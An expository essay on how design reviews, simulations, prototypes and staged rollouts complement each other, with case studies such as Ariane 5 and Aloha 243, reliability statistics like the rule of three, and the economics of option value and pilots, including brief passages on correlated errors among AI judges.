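# Prototypes, simulation and staged rollout as complements to reviewing designs on paper

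## What a design review can and cannot catch

Engineers have two main ways of finding out whether a design or plan will fail. In a design review, experts read the design and reason about how it could go wrong, without carrying it out. In a trial, they run the design, a part of it or a model of it, and see what happens. Computer simulations, rehearsals, prototypes, test flights and gradual releases are all trials. Large projects usually start with review, because reading a design costs much less than building it. But some flaws get past every reader and show up only when somebody carries out the design. These execution-only failures are a large part of the reason for paying for trials.

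### What happens in a review

*NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's requirements for systems engineering, illustrates how design reviews work. A mission passes through a series of reviews, from the first concept to readiness for flight. At each one, the project's technical team and other knowledgeable people look for weak points and thin margins, examine the designers' trade-offs, and judge whether the project is ready for the next step. They write up objections as discrepancies or requests for action. The review ends only when the parties agree on what to do about each objection and a senior official signs a memo.

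The Critical Design Review comes just before full-scale fabrication. The team presents a complete detailed design, lists every single point failure (a part whose failure alone would make the system fail) and explains why it accepted each one. Reviewers look for adequate margins, a credible account of the risks and a comprehensive test plan. They also expect the team to have run its planned test units or simulations by then, so the review draws on those results as well as on documents.

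Design reviews catch many problems, and the best evidence for this is a report on a failure they missed. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) lists the review process among the contributory factors, but it also describes reviews as the main means of preventing failures and credits them with handling "literally thousands" of problems in a programme of that size.

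### Finding a flaw and certifying that there is none

A design is sound only if it does what it should under every condition within its intended use, so a reviewer needs to find only one condition where it fails to show that it is flawed. A colleague may be able to check that failure in minutes, even if it took months to find. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) applies this idea to AI critics. It counts a criticism as valid only if it comes with a "witness", such as a counterexample, a violated constraint or a failing test, that a checker can confirm within a fixed budget.

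A reviewer can show that a design has a flaw by pointing to it, but can't show as simply that it has no flaws. Similarly, in logic, one assignment of values that makes a formula true proves that the formula can be true, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every formula that can't be true.

A reviewer's silence is weak evidence that a design is sound. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of research in economic theory with AI agents, makes the same point about a model that checks proofs. If the model fails to refute a claim, that shows only that those particular attempts failed. Written critiques can help reviewers find more flaws, however. In earlier work that *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes, people who saw model-written critiques next to a summary found about 50% more flaws than they found unaided.

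A missing safeguard is among the hardest flaws to point at, because it does not appear on the drawing. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), language models audited code accompanied by notes containing false alarms and false assurances. A model could refute an alarm by finding a safety check that existed, but to refute an assurance it had to establish that no such check existed anywhere. Three configurations of the DeepSeek model checked false alarms against the code in roughly three out of four answers, and false assurances in about one out of two. When the researchers asked a DeepSeek model outright to verify each claim, it could refute most of the false assurances, so the models had missed them mostly because they had not checked.

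### Why reviewers miss execution-only failures

There are three main reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes nobody knows the relevant fact about the world. In 1988 a large piece of the fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 on Aloha Airlines Flight 243 because tiny cracks along a row of rivets had suddenly joined into one long crack, which engineers had not thought possible between inspections. The sociologist Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls this an epistemic accident: a technical assumption turns out to be false although people had good reasons to hold it. More careful reading would not have helped, since the reviewers' textbooks contained the same mistake. (The line between an unknown fact and a neglected one is open to argument. The American accident investigators also faulted Aloha's maintenance.)

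In other cases everyone knows the parts, but the parts can interact in more ways than anyone can trace. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant came close to catastrophe in 1979 through a combination of a leak from a blocked filter, closed backup valves, a warning light hidden behind a tag and a second light that gave a false reading. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events normal accidents because they are inevitable in some systems, not because they are common. He expected them in systems that have many interacting parts and in which events follow one another too fast for people to step in.

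Trials are better at exposing epistemic accidents than normal ones. An epistemic accident will happen again wherever the same conditions recur, so a trial that reproduces them will probably expose it, and engineers can then correct the theory. A normal accident requires a coincidence, and Downer remarks that the same plant might run for ten thousand years without repeating the sequence at Three Mile Island. Running the assembled system lets the parts interact without anybody having to imagine how, but a modest number of runs without failure is weak evidence against a rare combination that would cause one.

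A design review can also miss a fault because the reviewers share the designers' assumptions. Ariane 5's guidance computers shut down in flight because the project had carried over software from Ariane 4 without checking it against the new rocket's trajectory.

This flaw was present in the design on paper. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with an upper limit. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error in such conversions. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For this variable, that reasoning held on Ariane 4, but horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5. The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so anyone working from that document had no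 prompt to compare the two rockets' trajectories. The backup computer ran identical software and failed about 0.05 seconds before the main one. A second reviewer who shares the first one's premise gives similarly little protection against an error in that premise. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended including people from outside the project in reviews, and asked that reviewers weigh the substance of arguments instead of confirming that somebody had done the verifications.

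Language models now do a good deal of this kind of checking, and with them researchers can put a number on shared error. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges (five small open models, each with two styles of prompt) choose the better of two answers, and compared the choices with trusted labels. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that a panel of *n* is worth is

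n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. With ten judges it gives about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as about 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

The formula measures lost information, not accuracy, and a majority of those three models still chose correctly 93% of the time. Mixing weaker and leading models helped independence most. When Hossain and colleagues added five of the weaker judges to a panel of six leading models, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, which gives some support to the Ariane board's faith in outsiders.

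Better models will not necessarily be more independent reviewers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grew more similar as their capabilities rose. Using models' internal activity instead of their written answers does not make their errors more independent either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared the written verdicts of 15 open models with those of probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairs of probes were both wrong on 9.1% of the false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written verdicts, but only because each probe was more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts.

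*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a method for finding software defects with teams of AI agents, and documents three cases in which the agents all agreed on a wrong finding. Argument among the agents caught errors of reasoning but not errors of fact, so the method also requires an actual test. A test can also mislead. A program meant to demonstrate a leak in an encryption library picked up its own calculation instead, and so confirmed a leak it had not observed.

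### The kinds of trial

Trials differ in how much they expose a design to real-world conditions. They usually progress from testing a computer model to releasing the finished product to all users.

| Trial | What happens | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A computer runs a model of the design and its surroundings | Whatever the modelers left out or got wrong |
| Rehearsal | People go through the plan's steps and decisions, as in a wargame or a tabletop exercise | Real stakes, and often the real equipment |
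| Prototype | Engineers run a working version that they built to learn from | Final manufacture, long wear, ordinary users |
| Limited release | A small share of users or places gets the real product | The other users, and full load |
| Full use | Everyone it is meant for gets it | Only time |

Each step down the table usually costs more and exposes more people to risk, so engineers move to the next step when the one above it cannot settle the question. For example, the heat shield of NASA's Orion capsule lost charred material in an unexpected way on an uncrewed flight in 2022.

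The table includes full use because people keep learning about a technology after it reaches that stage. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) treats the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment for as long as there is little operating experience with it. By that measure, a technology can be established in one respect and experimental in another. For example, fifty years of nuclear power have provided a lot of experience with running reactors but very little with storing their waste for up to 10,000 years.

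A more realistic test does not always reveal more. For Ariane 5, a simulation would have been enough. The project ran many simulations of the complete flight with much of the real equipment connected, but it simulated the guidance units in software. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that including the real units could have revealed the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events. Boeing's fatigue tests on the 737, by contrast, used real metal and real pressure but did not reveal the problem.

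### Four conditions for a trial

A trial can make up for what reviewers could not catch only if it resembles real use, any failure shows before the next decision, the harm stays contained, and the step can be reversed.

Boeing's test shows how hard it can be to make a trial resemble real use. Its engineers pressurized and depressurized a half-section of 737 fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal, and saw no major cracks. They counted pressure cycles because the theory at the time held that cycles were the main cause of fatigue. But the test section was new, well bonded and kept in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft had been flying since 1969 in warm, salty air, with badly bonded joints that let salt water in. The engineers had chosen the test conditions using the same theory that had misled people on paper. Similarly, the Ariane 5 specification left out the trajectory,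 and the equipment tests then left it out too. A trial checks the designers' assumptions only where its conditions don't come from those same assumptions. Downer adds that no test can include everything, since engineers must give up some realism to keep enough control to learn anything.

Staged rollout can also miss harm that takes years to appear. The political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, point out that persuasive evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and that lead and asbestos took longer. If a project takes a new step every year, a lag that long makes each step look safe, even though an earlier one may already have started the damage. Somebody also has to be looking for the harm, and when Morone and Woodhouse wrote, American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals, too many to examine one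 at a time.

A trial that covers everyone cannot contain the harm from an error. Morone and Woodhouse observe that some environmental policies affect the entire globe, so an error puts billions of people at risk at once and leaves no unaffected region to fall back on. Van de Poel therefore asks for deliberate scaling up, with each stage small enough that its failure would be survivable and informative enough to justify the next.

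Containing a harm is different from being able to reverse it. The loss of Ariane 5 was permanent but contained, with debris falling on about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. A faulty software update can reach every phone in a day and still be reversible if the maker can withdraw it the day after. Some harms cannot be reversed, such as the extinction of a species or the pollution of groundwater that takes centuries to renew itself. People's commitments can be as hard to undo as physical damage. Van de Poel discusses a dilemma that David Collingridge described. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows its social effects, and by the time the effects are clear, society may depend on it too much to change it. A reversible step therefore needs an organisation that is both able and willing to stop.

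### What review can do that trials cannot

Reviewers can reject a design before anyone is exposed to it, which matters most when the test that would settle whether the design is safe would itself do the damage. Morone and Woodhouse see little promise in waiting for errors to emerge when those errors could be catastrophic, and they put protection in advance first among the strategies they recommend. Van de Poel is much more favourable to learning by experiment, but his first condition is that people exhaust the other reasonable ways of learning about the risks.

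A simulation, like a review, puts nobody at risk. But someone has to judge on paper whether the simulation includes the factors that matter. Review can also cover more cases than a test. A sound argument about the largest value a variable can take applies to every possible flight, while a test flight covers only one. The Ariane engineers made the right kind of argument, but it rested on a false premise.

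Reviewers may wrongly reject a design because people tend to focus on vivid dangers when they try to foresee harm. Van de Poel gives the example of "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-replicating robots consume all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, the engineer who devised it, came to think it unlikely and less deserving of attention than other concerns about nanotechnology. A trial may show reviewers that they were wrong to approve a design, but they seldom find out that they were wrong to reject one, because nobody builds it.

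## What reviews and tests each find, and how much a clean test proves

Reviews and trials are easiest to compare in software, because a researcher can give people a program with known faults, have some of them read it and others run it, and count what each group finds. Researchers have done this since the 1970s. They still disagree about which method finds more faults, but there is much wider agreement that the two methods find different faults.

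### Reading code against running it

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran an experiment that several later groups repeated. They recruited 42 students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The four test programs were small, among them a text formatter and a database of references, and contained 34 faults. Most were mistakes by the original programmers, and the researchers planted others. Each person used three methods, each on a different program:

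- In code reading, they worked out from the source code what each piece did, built this up into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification.
- In functional testing, they chose test inputs from the specification, without seeing the code, and ran the program on them.
- In structural testing, they read the code and chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once. Only afterwards did they get the specification and check the outputs against it.

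The professionals found the most faults by reading the code, an average of 5.09 per program, against 4.47 with functional testing and 3.25 with structural testing. Reading was also faster, at 3.3 faults an hour against about 1.8 for either kind of testing. This surprised the professionals, who mostly used functional testing and thought it the most effective. The code had no comments, which if anything made reading harder. The students' results were less clear. In one group, reading and functional testing did equally well, and in the other, the three methods did not differ significantly.

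Across all methods and groups, people found only about half the faults, but readers and functional testers were better at finding different kinds. Readers caught nearly half of the interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, while functional testers caught under a third. Functional testers caught about two-thirds of the control faults, which send the program down the wrong path for some input, and readers caught fewer than half.

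A tester has to choose an input that makes the program fail and then notice the failure. Basili and Selby measured these two steps separately and found that the testers' inputs exposed 68% of the faults on average, but the testers noticed only 70% of those. The professionals' tests executed 97% of the statements on average, but this coverage did not correlate with the number of faults found.

The professionals also overestimated how many faults they had found. Their average guess was 75%, but the actual average was 50%. The readers' guesses had a correlation of 0.79 with their actual scores, while the functional testers' guesses had no significant correlation with theirs. People who have just watched a program pass may therefore be poor judges of how many faults are left.

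In 1997 a British group repeated the comparison and also studied the methods in combination. Wood, Roper and colleagues presented the replication in a conference paper, *Comparing and Combining Software Defect Detection Techniques* (1997). *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (1997), a journal article by three of the same researchers, Roper, Wood and Miller, covers 47 students who worked on small C programs. The three methods performed about equally well on their own, and which did best depended on the program and its faults. They were "consistently much more effective" when used together.

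The largest set of replications seems to favour testing. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, ran the experiment eight times at four universities, with about 450 students. Two testing methods each caught about 79% of the faults, and reading caught 47%. However, the researchers scored the methods differently. Testers got credit for writing a test that would expose a fault, whether or not they noticed the failure, and at one university the students never ran their tests. Readers got credit only for faults they reported. If these testers had overlooked failures as often as Basili and Selby's did, their 79% would fall to about 55%, not far above the 47% for reading.

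In another controlled experiment, Runeson and Andrews found that testing detected significantly more defects, while inspection traced a larger share of the defects it detected to their source. But the testers took longer, and the difference in defects found per hour was not significant. Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006), in *What do we know about defect detection methods*, compared 12 studies and called the results somewhat inconclusive. They recommend inspection for requirements and designs, and testing for code, which also makes practical sense because a requirements document can't be run.

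### Why a mixture finds more

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows mathematically why it matters whether a team repeats reading or testing, even if the two are about equally good.

Let *a* be the chance that a reader misses a particular fault, and *b* the chance that a tester misses it. Both vary from fault to fault, because some faults are harder to find than others. Writing E for the average over all faults, the share that survives two independent readings is

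E(a²) = E(a)² + Var(a),

and the share that survives one reading and one test is

E(ab) = E(a)E(b) + Cov(a, b).

The variance in the first formula can't be negative, so a second reading does worse than simple multiplication suggests unless every fault is equally hard to find. The faults that the first reader misses tend to be hard for the second reader too. The covariance in the second formula can be negative, which happens when the faults that are hard for readers tend to be easy for testers. Combining reading with testing then does better than multiplication suggests.

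Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Twenty-seven students looked for faults in two programs by reading them, and 36 students did so by testing them. Each program contained eight faults, all taken from those researchers had seen at signalling contractors. Some faults were far easier to find by one method. For example, 94% of testers but only 15% of readers missed one fault, while 81% of readers but only 28% of testers missed another.

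From these miss rates, the researchers calculated that two readings would leave 24.4% of the faults undetected, two rounds of testing 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. Replacing the second reading with a test would therefore help, even though reading was the better method on its own. One of each left the fewest faults on both programs, although on one of them the covariance was slightly positive. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because they are calculated from individual scores and the study used students and only 16 faults. More generally, if two rounds of either method would leave the same number of faults, one round of each will leave fewer, as long as the methods differ in which faults they find hard.

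The same reasoning applies to AI reviewers. Hossain and colleagues found that language models share errors when they judge answers. If they also share errors when they read code, a second model adds less than an independent reviewer would, and running the code may add more than the second model does.

A count of faults doesn't show how often each one causes a failure. One fault may crash a program every day and another once in a century, so a method that finds many faults may hardly improve reliability. Users care about how often the system fails, and a trial can measure that directly, up to a point.

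### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it is used, and that it has just passed *n* independent trials without a failure. The probability of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p* is large, a clean run of any length would be a remarkable coincidence. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

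p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be about 3% after 100 clean trials. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 clean trials (29,956 by the exact formula). A thousand trials would help little, because a system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing them all.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate is above the bound, a run this clean occurs less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

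The derivation assumes that the trials are independent, that testers notice every failure, and that the trials resemble real use.

Boeing's fatigue test on the 737 ran 150,000 pressure cycles on the same piece of metal, so the cycles were not independent trials. If they had been, they would have put the failure rate below 1 in 50,000 per cycle, with 95% confidence. As evidence about the whole fleet, the test was closer to a single trial, and after one clean trial the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 95%.

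A clean test proves less when testers miss failures, as Basili and Selby's did. If testers notice only 70% of failures, the bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.3/n, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 43,000 trials instead of 30,000. This assumes they miss failures at random. If nobody could recognize a certain kind of failure, no number of trials would put a bound on its rate.

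The most important assumption is that the trials resemble real use. For software, testers try to ensure this by drawing inputs at random from the operational profile, which lists the inputs the system will receive in service and how often each will occur. If the profile is wrong, the calculated bound applies to a different use of the system. Even after a million successful Ariane 4 flights, the rule of three would have given no bound on how often the same guidance software would fail on Ariane 5's trajectory. Strictly speaking, changing the system also restarts the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

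### Failure rates too low to test for

Running 30,000 trials is practical for many products, but that is far too few for an aircraft's flight controls. A common requirement for a flight-critical system is at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion flights without a failure, or 30 billion hours, which would take a thousand copies of the system, running day and night, about 3,400 years.

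In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude from this kind of calculation that statistical methods can't establish such reliability. They also examine two possible ways around the problem.

To use a reliability growth model, engineers fix each fault as it appears, record the lengthening times between failures, and extend the trend into the future. Butler and Finelli found that these models don't remove the need for excessive testing. The models need failures as data, and once a system is nearly reliable enough for an aircraft, the next failure may not occur for thousands of years. Engineers who stop testing earlier have to trust that the trend will continue far beyond their data.

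The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and run them side by side. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 flights. If the failures are independent, both versions fail together only once in 10 billion flights. Testing each version separately would take about 300,000 clean flights, which is a lot but imaginable.

This calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues note that some inputs, such as landing an aircraft in turbulent wind shear, are harder than others for any programmer to handle, so versions tend to fail on the same ones, as earlier experiments had found. If only one failure in a hundred coincides with a failure of the other version, the pair fails once in 10 million flights, a thousand times the calculated rate. To measure how often failures coincide, engineers would have to observe an event almost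 as rare as the one they set out to rule out. Butler and Finelli therefore conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at this level of reliability.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. Besides testing and growth models, it considers calculations of a system's reliability from that of its parts, and informal arguments that the engineers followed good practice. Together, these support a stronger claim than any one of them does alone, but not one strong enough for the most critical systems. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

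Some of the programs now flying may be perfect, but no feasible test could distinguish a perfect program from one that fails once in ten million flights. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, even though it acknowledges that such testing can rarely demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

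### How far a self-driving car must drive

Self-driving cars made this problem familiar outside aviation. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. That would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years.

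The rule of three also gives the minimum mileage needed to compare death rates. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Paddock told GlobalSpec that the most any developer had logged by then was about 1.3 million miles.

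The fleet is also unlikely to have no deaths at all. Each death raises the bound, so the fleet has to drive further to show the same thing:

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on deaths per mile, after *n* miles | Miles needed to rule out the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 580 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 960 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1.56 billion |

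A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail the test in the first row. If self-driving cars caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers do, they would have only about a one-in-five chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Showing that the cars are somewhat better than people takes much more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares three estimates: 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement (RAND), 5 billion for 50% (Volvo) and 30 billion for 99.9% (Mobileye, a maker of driving systems).

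RAND's figure of 5 billion miles is easy to reproduce. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths, and a fleet that is 20% safer would cause about 43.6. Chance alone could easily add 11 deaths to the fleet's count, just enough to erase the difference. However, RAND's and Mobileye's estimates are not very consistent with each other. By the rule of three, showing a 99.9% improvement would take about 275 billion miles without a death, nine times Mobileye's figure.

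*Automated Driving System Safety* argues that all three rely on the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes, based on the upper confidence limit of the fleet's rate. The objection matters a great deal for a fleet with one or two deaths, but less for RAND's calculation, where the expected count is above 40 and the Gaussian is a reasonable approximation.

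Robotaxi fleets have since driven far more than 1.3 million miles, but estimating their death rate takes an enormous distance. After 100 million miles without a death, the upper bound would still be 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Such a record would be encouraging, but the cars could still be much safer than human drivers or noticeably more dangerous.

### Ways to need fewer trials

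Engineers have several replies to these numbers, and each replaces trials with an assumption.

The rule of three uses only the test result, but engineers also have experience with similar systems, reviews of the design, and sometimes a mathematical proof about part of it. A Bayesian calculation combines this earlier evidence with the test data, and can treat it as a number of failure-free hours already completed. If the earlier evidence counts as *b* hours and the test adds *t* more without a failure, a common form of the calculation gives an expected failure rate of 1/(b + t) per hour.

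If engineers give no weight to prior evidence, a system that has run for a year without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another year without failing. If they rely heavily on prior evidence, the test adds almost nothing. For example, to claim a rate of one failure in a billion hours after a 10,000-hour test, they must treat the prior evidence as equivalent to nearly a billion hours of failure-free operation. That may be justified for a simple device much like its predecessors, but for new software it mostly means assuming the reliability they set out to show. A proof can add valuable evidence, but it shows only that the program meets its specification, which may be incomplete, as Ariane 5's was.

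Testers can also concentrate the trials where failures are likely, since they learn nothing from most miles on an empty motorway. If dangerous situations make up one mile in a thousand, and the car fails only in those, then 275,000 miles of dangerous situations provide as much evidence as 275 million miles of ordinary driving. Accelerated testing and scenario tests use this idea, and GlobalSpec lists both among the alternatives to road mileage.

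The saving depends on the engineers listing every dangerous situation and knowing how common each one is. Accelerated tests miss failures in situations that nobody thought dangerous, and only ordinary driving can put an upper limit on how often those failures happen. Boeing's test was also accelerated, but it sped up only the pressure cycles, not the effects of salt air.

A third approach is to count less serious, more common events. If minor crashes or near misses happen a thousand times as often as deaths, a fleet needs roughly a thousandth of the miles to estimate their rate. To estimate the death rate from them, though, engineers need to know how many minor events occur for each death, and the ratio for human drivers may not hold for a machine. A self-driving car might almost never bump the car in front and still, very rarely, fail to detect a lorry across the road while travelling at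 full speed. Its low rate of minor crashes would then make it look safer than it is. The only direct way to check the ratio is to count deaths, so near misses are most useful as an early warning that a rollout should stop, and a low count is weaker evidence that it is safe to continue.

Finally, engineers can require less reliability from the software. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can't show a low enough failure rate for avionics, but questions whether it has to. A software failure need not cause an accident if a pilot or a mechanical backup catches it. If the software fails once in 100,000 flights and the backup misses one failure in 10,000, an accident happens once in a billion flights, and engineers can test for both of those rates. But the same multiplication gave wrong answers for software versions, and it is right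 here only if the backup still works in the conditions that made the software fail. Ariane 5's backup computer ran the same program as the main one and failed before it.

If none of these assumptions is safe enough, the remaining evidence has to come from real use. Kalra and Paddock doubt that anyone can be certain that self-driving cars are safe before the public rides in them, and they call for regulations that can change as the evidence comes in. The same arithmetic determines how much a cautious first release can reveal.

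## The value of deciding in stages

When no affordable test can show that a technology is safe, people can still adopt it in stages. They can release it to a few users, or build one plant, and look at the results before going further. This helps only if the early results are informative and arrive while people can still stop. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that technologies rarely meet both conditions at the same time.

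### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge describes a problem he calls the dilemma of control. When a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to justify restricting it, and by the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. These effects are now easy to see, but they are hard to change because other technologies have come to depend on the car and would have to change too. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

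### Decisions that are easy to correct

Most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on better prediction. Collingridge thought these attempts were hopeless because he believed, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that people will always make mistakes and that no decision can be fully justified in advance. He recommended choosing decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake can be found quickly and cheaply, does little damage in the meantime, and costs little to fix.

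Genus and Stirling's 2018 review of Collingridge's work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describes several related strategies. Decision-makers can keep more than one technical option alive. They can choose systems that perform almost as well after a wrong decision as after the right one. If they don't know what a remedy would cost, they can favour options with low fixed costs, so they lose less if they have to abandon one. Collingridge also named features that make a technology inflexible: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, prefabricated high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. A large power station may produce cheaper electricity than many small ones, but its owner has spent most of the money before learning whether the design was a mistake.

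Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive, but Croy objects that his theory gives no way to decide how much of it to pay for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Collingridge's answer was that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with the world. That seems right for comparing two designs, since lead times and sunk costs are visible early. But the comparison doesn't show whether the more flexible design is worth its higher price, because that depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be.

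Croy also points out that people are seldom completely ignorant of a technology's future effects. The effects of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908. He would therefore want some of the technologies under development to be easy to correct, but would not require this of all of them.

### What an open choice is worth

Economists had put a value on flexibility a few years earlier. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year studied decisions that permanently destroy something whose value is still uncertain. The usual example, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through, is a forest that its owner could clear for farming.

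Suppose, with invented numbers, that farming would be worth 80 in the first period and 120 in the second. The standing forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to turn out to be worth 300, perhaps because of some valuable plant, or only 40.

| Choice | Forest turns out valuable | Forest turns out ordinary | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 200 | 200 | 200 |
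| Preserve it for good | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| Wait, then choose | 320 | 140 | 230 |

An owner who compares only the first two rows will clear the forest. Waiting is better than either, because the owner can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. This gain comes from what the owner learns by the second period. If the owner learned nothing, waiting would be worth only 190, and clearing the forest at once would be better. The gain doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since the table compares plain averages.

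Business investment has the same structure. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) treats the chance to invest as a real option, similar to a financial option to buy a share later at a fixed price. In one of their examples, a factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and from next year the price will be either 300 or 100 forever, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth 600, so by the ordinary rule the firm should build. But waiting a year is worth 773, because the firm can then avoid building if the price falls.

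The environmental and business versions are closely related but not the same. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they are equivalent, but according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher later conceded that they are equal only in special cases. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains the difference. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the forest is still standing. In the table it is 40, the difference between waiting with learning (230) and waiting without it (190). Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 30, the net gain over the best choice available today. It is 10 lower because it subtracts what the owner gives up by not clearing the forest immediately.

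There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries. By contrast, 158 people surveyed about cleaning up a lake in Iowa valued another year to learn before committing at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

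### When a pilot pays

The forest's owner learns simply by waiting. Often people have to pay to learn, by running a pilot.

Suppose that fully deploying a new product gains 100 with probability 0.8 and loses 500 with probability 0.2. Its expected value is 80 − 100 = −20, so an organisation that has to choose now should not deploy it. A pilot costs 5 and, if the product is harmful, detects the harm with probability *d*. Running the pilot and then deploying unless it reveals harm is worth

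−5 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × (1 − d) × 500 = −25 + 100d.

Not deploying is worth zero, so the pilot is worth running only if *d*, the probability that it detects the harm, is above 0.25. The pilot is worth 25 if it detects the harm half the time and 75 if it always does.

A weak pilot is a waste of money because its result shouldn't change the decision. Full deployment breaks even when the chance of harm is about 17%. If the pilot has only a 10% chance of detecting harm in a harmful design, a clean result lowers the chance of harm from 20% to about 18%, so deployment still isn't worthwhile. If the pilot has a 50% chance of detecting it, a clean result lowers the chance of harm to 11%, which makes deployment worthwhile.

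The pilot has to be larger when the harm is rarer. If the harm affects one user in 10,000 and staff recognize every case, the pilot needs about 2,900 users for *d* to reach 0.25. If the harm takes ten years to appear, as it may with a chemical like lead in petrol, *d* is zero for a one-year pilot of any size.

The formula leaves out several things that make pilots less attractive:

- **False alarms.** If a harmless product looks harmful in the pilot with probability *f*, the organisation loses 80*f* on average by abandoning good products. With a 10% false-alarm rate, *d* has to be above 0.33.
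- **Delay.** If the pilot takes so long that a tenth of the gain is lost, its value falls by 8, which also raises the threshold to 0.33.
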